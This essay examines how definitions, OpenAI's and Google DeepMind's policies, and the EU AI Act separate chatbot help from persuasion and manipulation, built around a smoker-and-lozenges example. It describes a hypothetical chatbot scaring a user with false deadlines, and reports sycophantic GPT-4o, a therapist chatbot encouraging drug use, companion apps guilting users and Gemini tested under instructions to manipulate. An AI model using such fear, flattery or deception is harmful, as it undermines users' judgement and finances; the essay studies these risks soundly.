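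The possibility that covert persuasion has succeeded unnoticed is not evidence that it has, and on its own could explain away any failure to find an effect. An experiment avoids this problem because the researchers know who received the covert arguments and can compare their opinions with everyone else's, whether or not anyone noticed the persuasion. Velez and colleagues ran such an experiment and found very little effect. Their result covers one economic policy, though, and a covert persuader could choose subjects that people bring to chatbots more often, such as health or money.

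## How definitions, company rules and law separate help from manipulation

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he wants to stop smoking. He has tried twice before, and his father died of lung cancer. The chatbot could answer in very different ways.

A chatbot could offer a smoker a plan for quitting. It asks what made him start again last time, and he says it was evenings in the pub. It explains how nicotine patches and lozenges work, suggests meeting his friends somewhere else for a few weeks, and offers to help him pick a date.

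In a sales pitch, the AI could say that it works for a lozenge company and hopes he will buy the company's lozenges. It could describe real trials in which lozenges helped people quit, but not mention that a rival brand costs half as much.

Or it could try to scare him. Without saying who runs it, it could tell him that his father also thought he had time, that his next cigarette could kill him, and that only a £90 lozenge programme can save him, if he signs up by midnight.

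Most people would call the plan help, the pitch advertising and the scare manipulation, but explaining why is harder. Help depends on whose goal the chatbot serves and manipulation depends on how it exerts its influence, so the two are not opposites. A chatbot that terrified the man into quitting would be manipulating him, even though quitting was what he had asked for.

### Six possible dividing lines

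| Test | Quitting plan | Sales pitch | Scare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it serve his goal? | Yes | Partly | Perhaps |
| Are the claims true? | Yes | Yes, with an omission | No |
| Can he inspect the reasons? | Yes | Yes | Hardly, before midnight |
| Does he know the aim? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it exploit a weakness? | No | No | Yes |
| Does harm follow? | Probably not | He may overpay | Unclear, since he may quit |

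The scare does badly on most of these tests, but it would pass several with small changes to the case. If he buys the lozenges and never smokes again, the scare has served his goal. A health service with nothing to sell could use the same tactic for his own good.

Accuracy doesn't reliably separate help from manipulation either. The chatbot could drop the claim that only one programme can save him and still frighten him with true statements, such as that his father died and that smoking causes lung cancer. A chatbot can also get a fact wrong without manipulating anyone.

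According to Simon, persuasion gives people reasons they can examine and reject, while manipulation uses deception to avoid that scrutiny. This distinction suits the sales pitch, because the man can look up the trials. It is less clear how it applies to the conversations that persuade people most. In the contest with expert humans, a listener could have checked any one of the AI's roughly 37 claims, but not all of them in 14 minutes.

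Disclosure matters to people: in one experiment, revealing a chatbot's persuasive instructions roughly halved its effect. But the scare would still frighten people even if the chatbot admitted it was selling something.

Asking whether the chatbot exploits a weakness comes closest to identifying what seems wrong with the scare. But the man's fear of cancer is also a good reason to quit, and a doctor who tells him how quitting will lower his risk appeals to the same fear. The doctor helps him judge the danger, whereas the chatbot exaggerates it and gives him until midnight to decide.

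Harm is the hardest test to apply in advance, because the scare might add ten years to his life, and the quitting plan might fail and leave him miserable.

### Rational persuasion and manipulation

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) combine several of these tests in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They define persuasion as influence that a person could at least in theory resist, and they include both rational persuasion and manipulation in it. They separate it from coercion, which uses incentives nobody could resist, such as a threat of violence, and from exploitation, which takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances.

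An AI's output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

- it is likely to influence someone in the same sense
- it does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information
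- it does so in a way likely to undermine the person's autonomy or the quality of their decision-making

The last condition is needed because almost any message triggers some mental shortcut. The quitting plan might list patches before lozenges, and some people would favour patches just because of the order, but this would hardly damage their ability to decide. The scare meets all three conditions because it misrepresents the alternatives, uses fear and a deadline to hurry him, and leaves him less able to compare ways of quitting.

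The definition does not require anyone to have intended the manipulation. Many philosophical accounts do, including one that El-Sayed and colleagues quote, in which manipulation is intentional and covert. Leaving out intention makes sense for chatbots, because it is unclear whether a language model intends anything, and its developer may not have wanted the behaviour. OpenAI, for example, does not appear to have intended GPT-4o to flatter users. The definition also leaves out secrecy, which is more contentious. El-Sayed and colleagues note that many accounts treat secrecy as important, but cite the philosopher Michael Klenk, who argues that manipulation can happen in the open.

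Rational persuasion can involve emotion. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that emotions can inform good reasoning, so the man's grief for his father can properly count in his decision. In their terms, influence bypasses reason when it works outside a person's awareness, and counters reason when it stirs up a feeling that the person notices but that overrides their judgement. The scare counters the man's reason, because it overrides his judgement even though he knows he is frightened and may even know that he should wait until morning.

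They also distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm comes from the way a system influences someone. Manipulation always involves some process harm, because manipulating a person fails to respect their ability to decide. Outcome harm comes from what the person then does or believes, and honest persuasion can cause it too. For example, an AI might give someone excellent reasons to eat better, and that person might then develop an eating disorder.

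El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process harm, partly because outcomes vary so much between people. Counting calories may help one user and endanger another who is underweight. Developers can also look for manipulative methods before they release a model and before anyone is hurt.

El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the distinction gets blurry in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who explains the proven benefits of exercise but also shames clients about their bodies. They also say that arguments in technical language that the listener cannot understand are manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. By that reasoning, a chatbot could manipulate the smoker even with dozens of accurate claims about pharmacology, if it had learned that he would be impressed by them but unable to follow them.

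### Warmth and tailoring in teaching and care

Good teachers are friendly, notice when a pupil is losing heart and choose examples the pupil cares about, and good nurses do much the same. People are more inclined to agree with someone they like, so warmth persuades partly for reasons unrelated to the merits of the case. If that counts as exploiting a mental shortcut, a great deal of good teaching and care meets the definition of manipulation, and a chatbot could avoid manipulating people only by treating everyone with the same indifference.

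El-Sayed and colleagues rank methods of persuasion by their risk of process harm. Deception and tactics such as inducing fear carry the highest risk. Seeming human, building trust and rapport, and changing how choices are presented are in the middle. Personalisation carries the lowest risk. They even suggest that a persuader can have a responsibility to tailor its reasons, for instance by offering arguments for taking a break to someone with a history of burnout. Similarly, a chatbot recommending the train could stress speed to one traveller and emissions to another, depending on what matters to each.

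Whether personalisation helps or manipulates therefore depends on what the chatbot adapts to. Asking the smoker about the pub fits the plan to his circumstances, while bringing up his father's death because he seems anxious uses his vulnerability to pressure him. Both use personal information, so a ban on personalisation would rule out the helpful question as well as the cruel one. The therapist chatbot that encouraged drug use only in users described as dependent is an extreme example of adapting to vulnerability.

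The reply is less convincing about warmth. El-Sayed and colleagues give trust and rapport an intermediate risk partly because, in their view, AI systems have no emotions or bonds, and friendly behaviour can falsely suggest that they do. But a chatbot can be kind without claiming to feel anything. "Quitting after twenty years is hard" is warm and true, while "I'd be heartbroken to lose you" implies that the chatbot has feelings, much like the companion apps that claimed to need users who were leaving. A ranking that puts both sentences under rapport misses this difference.

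Warmth may also affect beliefs less than this worry implies, since removing much of it from the conspiracy conversations did not make them noticeably less persuasive. Its effect on whether people keep using a chatbot could be different.

El-Sayed and colleagues describe their ranking as a way to decide which problems to tackle first, not as an exact science. They list anchoring (setting an early reference point) among the ways of altering a choice that carry some process harm, but Wei and colleagues treated it as acceptable when they trained their courtroom prosecutors. The same model behaviour could therefore pass one team's test for manipulation and fail another's.

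### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers severe risks from its models' capabilities. The company's Model Spec is its formal framework for how those models should behave (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026).

In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk category and rated models from low to critical. It removed the category in April 2025. The revised framework focuses on harms as severe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

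The decision is defensible given that threshold, because opinion shifts of around ten points that mostly fade within months are far less severe than thousands of deaths. But it replaced a capability threshold, which can delay a model's release, with a rule about behaviour, which is weaker because it protects people only if the model follows it. OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update ten days after announcing the change.

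OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, organising it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This is close to the autonomy condition in El-Sayed and colleagues' definition.

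The revision also addresses who decides what a user wants. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may raise a consequence the user has overlooked, such as regret over an angry email. It should not treat its prediction of what the user would conclude as a decision the user has made. A chatbot that scared the smoker for his own good would break this rule even if he later thanked it.

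One example in the Spec closely resembles the smoker's case. A user asks the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate cake. The model should ask whether they want to make an exception, and place the order if they say yes. thezvi would let people bind themselves more firmly. Many smokers might agree, since someone who sets a rule on Sunday often expects to break it on Friday night. But to enforce that rule, a chatbot has to resist what the user is telling it now, and a model that learns to do this could also learn to override people who have simply changed their minds.

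The Spec requires the model to be open about its assumptions when it personalises answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a user comparing job offers who has said earlier that predictable hours matter to them. The model may use that priority if it says so and lets the user correct it, but it should not slant its answers without telling the user. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that a user who has called themselves a committed Democrat should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision, unless they explicitly ask for a partisan view.

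OpenAI's Model Spec mostly leaves style to the user. In 2025, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described a warm, empathetic and helpful default manner, but the October revision removed most of this guidance. The Spec therefore regulates how the model uses a person's trust much more than how friendly it sounds.

These rules favour the quitting plan and can permit the pitch. Developers who build products on OpenAI's models can direct them within OpenAI's limits, and can explicitly ask for a particular perspective. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledged that users may not see a developer's instructions and that users and developers may have different goals. The scare conflicts with the honesty value. The 2025 Spec also contained a "red line", one of OpenAI's highest-level commitments, against letting anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy.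 thezvi reports that the red lines did not change in 2026.

CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's statement that its current models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about how they should behave. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was supposed to be realistically optimistic but gave the user unrealistic guarantees, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered more balanced encouragement. Both models are old now, but a user could easily mistake this sort of misrepresentation, such as a promise that their attempt to quit will definitely work, for kindness.

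### Google DeepMind's tests on people

Google DeepMind took the opposite course from OpenAI in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The company judged that Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, had not reached the threshold.

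*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on the tests behind that judgement, the experiments with 10,101 people in which Gemini argued for a hidden goal. The team measured propensity and efficacy separately. Propensity is how often the model uses manipulative methods, which corresponds to process harm. Efficacy is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour, which stands in for outcome harm.

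To measure propensity, a language model searched each reply for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- turning people against another group
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The propensity score is the share of replies that contain at least one cue. If a chatbot sends ten replies and three contain a cue, it scores 30%, even if one of those three contains four cues. The researchers checked the judge against human annotations of 499 replies.

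The attempt to scare the smoker would be easy to catch because it appeals to fear and sets a deadline. The quitting plan could be harder to classify if it mentioned his risk of cancer. Counting cues also doesn't measure how serious each one is.

To measure efficacy, the researchers asked people about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some talked to Gemini, with or without instructions to manipulate them, and others read information cards that also favoured one side. Participants could then act on their views. In the policy studies, they could say that they would sign a petition and donate some of their bonus to a civic group. In the investment studies, they could stake money on their chosen strategy, and in the health studies they could give up part of their bonus for a trial of a supplement. The civic groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, as participants learned afterwards.

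The results are odds ratios. If, for example, 40 out of 100 people agree to sign a petition after talking to the chatbot and 25 out of 100 do so after reading the cards, the odds are 40 to 60 and 25 to 75, or about 0.67 and 0.33, so the odds ratio is 2. This measures the chatbot's advantage over one-sided reading material, not its whole effect, because the cards may have persuaded people too.

| Subject | Where Gemini did better than the cards | Where telling it to manipulate helped |
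|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Beliefs and agreeing in principle to act | No significant difference |
| Investments | Beliefs and staking money | Strengthening an existing belief |
| Health | Reversing a belief, when told to manipulate | Reversing a belief |

Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity only in the policy studies, where they had checked the judge's accuracy. Telling Gemini to manipulate more than tripled the share of replies with manipulative cues, but did not make it significantly more effective. How often a model tries to manipulate is therefore a poor guide to how well it succeeds, at least on policy. This fits the evidence that political persuasion depends mostly on facts, because Gemini could argue its case with or without the instruction to manipulate.

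The investment and health results are less reassuring, because telling Gemini to manipulate increased some effects in those studies. People probably know less about an unfamiliar fund or supplement than about a national policy, and have less reason to resist. In the health studies, Gemini without instructions to manipulate was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's existing beliefs. Because results differ by subject, a test on one can give the wrong impression about another.

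Results from one country may not carry over to others. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between the UK and the US showed no significant difference.

Efficacy also counts every change of mind, including those caused by honest arguments, so it cannot show that a person was manipulated. The comparison between the two versions of Gemini provides better evidence because software assigned people to them at random, but the instruction to manipulate may have changed more than the eight cues. No ethical experiment can cause the severe harm that DeepMind's threshold describes, so the company has to use experiments with small bonuses and fictitious supplements to judge how a model might affect much bigger decisions.

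### The EU prohibition

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some kinds of manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) concerns the methods a system uses, and Article 5(1)(b) concerns the people it targets. Both apply to anyone who sells, supplies or uses an AI system in the EU.

| Element | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
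| Distortion | Materially distorts behaviour by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise would not have | Materially distorts behaviour |
| Purpose | Distortion is the objective or the effect | Distortion is the objective or the effect |
| Harm | Causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | Causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm |

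A case has to meet every element in a column. The European Commission explained how it interprets the prohibitions in guidelines published in February 2025.

A subliminal technique works below a person's awareness, such as an image that flashes by too quickly to notice. Manipulative techniques exploit biases or weaknesses, and deceptive ones present false or misleading information. The Commission reads the word "purposefully" more broadly than its ordinary meaning, which seems to require a human plan. In its guidelines, the Commission recognises that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they earn a higher reward from human feedback. If courts accept this reading, a company could not defend a chatbot like the simulated therapist simply by saying that nobody had told it to manipulate people.

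Under Article 5(1)(a), a technique counts as distortion only if it weakens someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The guidelines contrast this with lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to evaluate it. They don't exclude appeals to emotion from lawful persuasion.

This element could be hard to prove for one person. Experiments can measure how many more people in a group acted after a persuasive conversation, but usually can't identify which of them would have acted anyway. If 30% of people buy the lozenges after the scare and 10% buy them after a neutral chat, the scare changed at least some buyers' decisions, but any particular buyer might have bought them anyway.

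The Act's requirement of significant harm excludes many cases that would count as manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition. The Act's preamble mentions important adverse effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests, and says that harm can build up over time. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, while their tests also count manipulative attempts that fail or do little damage. Legislators have good reason to set a narrower test, because a ban on every manipulative sentence would be impossible to enforce and would catch a lot of ordinary advertising. But a narrower test also lets a company use methods that disrespect people's judgement as long as the likely damage stays small.

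The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and national authorities have been able to impose fines since August 2025. For a large company, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on how to interpret the law.

### The three answers under the law

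The quitting plan uses no prohibited technique. The sales pitch doesn't either, as long as the company advertises lawfully, because under the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Leaving out a cheaper rival is cherry-picking, which El-Sayed and colleagues list among the ways to alter a choice, but a seller that has identified itself as one is not posing as an impartial adviser.

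The scare probably meets the first two elements of Article 5(1)(a), because it deceives him about his options, and the fear and the deadline make an informed decision harder. But if the only result is that he spends £90 and stops smoking, it is hard to see significant harm. The Commission's guidelines include a similar example, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people give up habits such as smoking. The Commission concludes that significant harm is unlikely, because any discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it.

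The answer depends on the consequences. The same words could break the law if the chatbot persuaded him to spend his savings on a worthless cure or to stop taking medicine he needed.

Article 5(1)(b) adds little protection for this man. Fear and bereavement are not on its list of vulnerabilities, and his dependence on nicotine would count only if it amounted to a disability. The provision would be more relevant if the chatbot had targeted him because he was 15 or deep in debt.

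Consumer law fills part of the gap. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans sellers from rushing buyers by falsely claiming that an offer lasts only a short time, and from falsely claiming that a product can cure an illness. Both bans apply even without significant harm, so an invented midnight deadline would be illegal even if the lozenges worked. But the directive covers only businesses dealing with consumers, so a public health campaign that used the same scare with nothing to sell could fall outside both laws.

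Political persuasion is another difficult case. A covert chatbot that changes someone's view of a tax has not obviously damaged their health or finances, and the effect on any one person may be tiny even if it matters across an electorate. The Act's ban also covers harm to groups, but it is unclear how a court would decide whether a shift of a few points in opinion was significant.

A separate part of the Act requires chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. It doesn't require chatbots to disclose whom they represent or what they are meant to persuade the user of, although that kind of disclosure reduced persuasion in the experiment on British policies.

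The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies behind the most powerful models that sign it must assess four risks: harmful manipulation, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. On manipulation, the code mainly covers influence over large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. OpenAI and Google have both signed, so OpenAI has agreed to assess manipulation even though it dropped persuasion from its own framework. Such an assessment might show that a model could run a harmful campaign, but it would not protect an individual smoker from a chatbot that a lozenge company had set up to frighten him.
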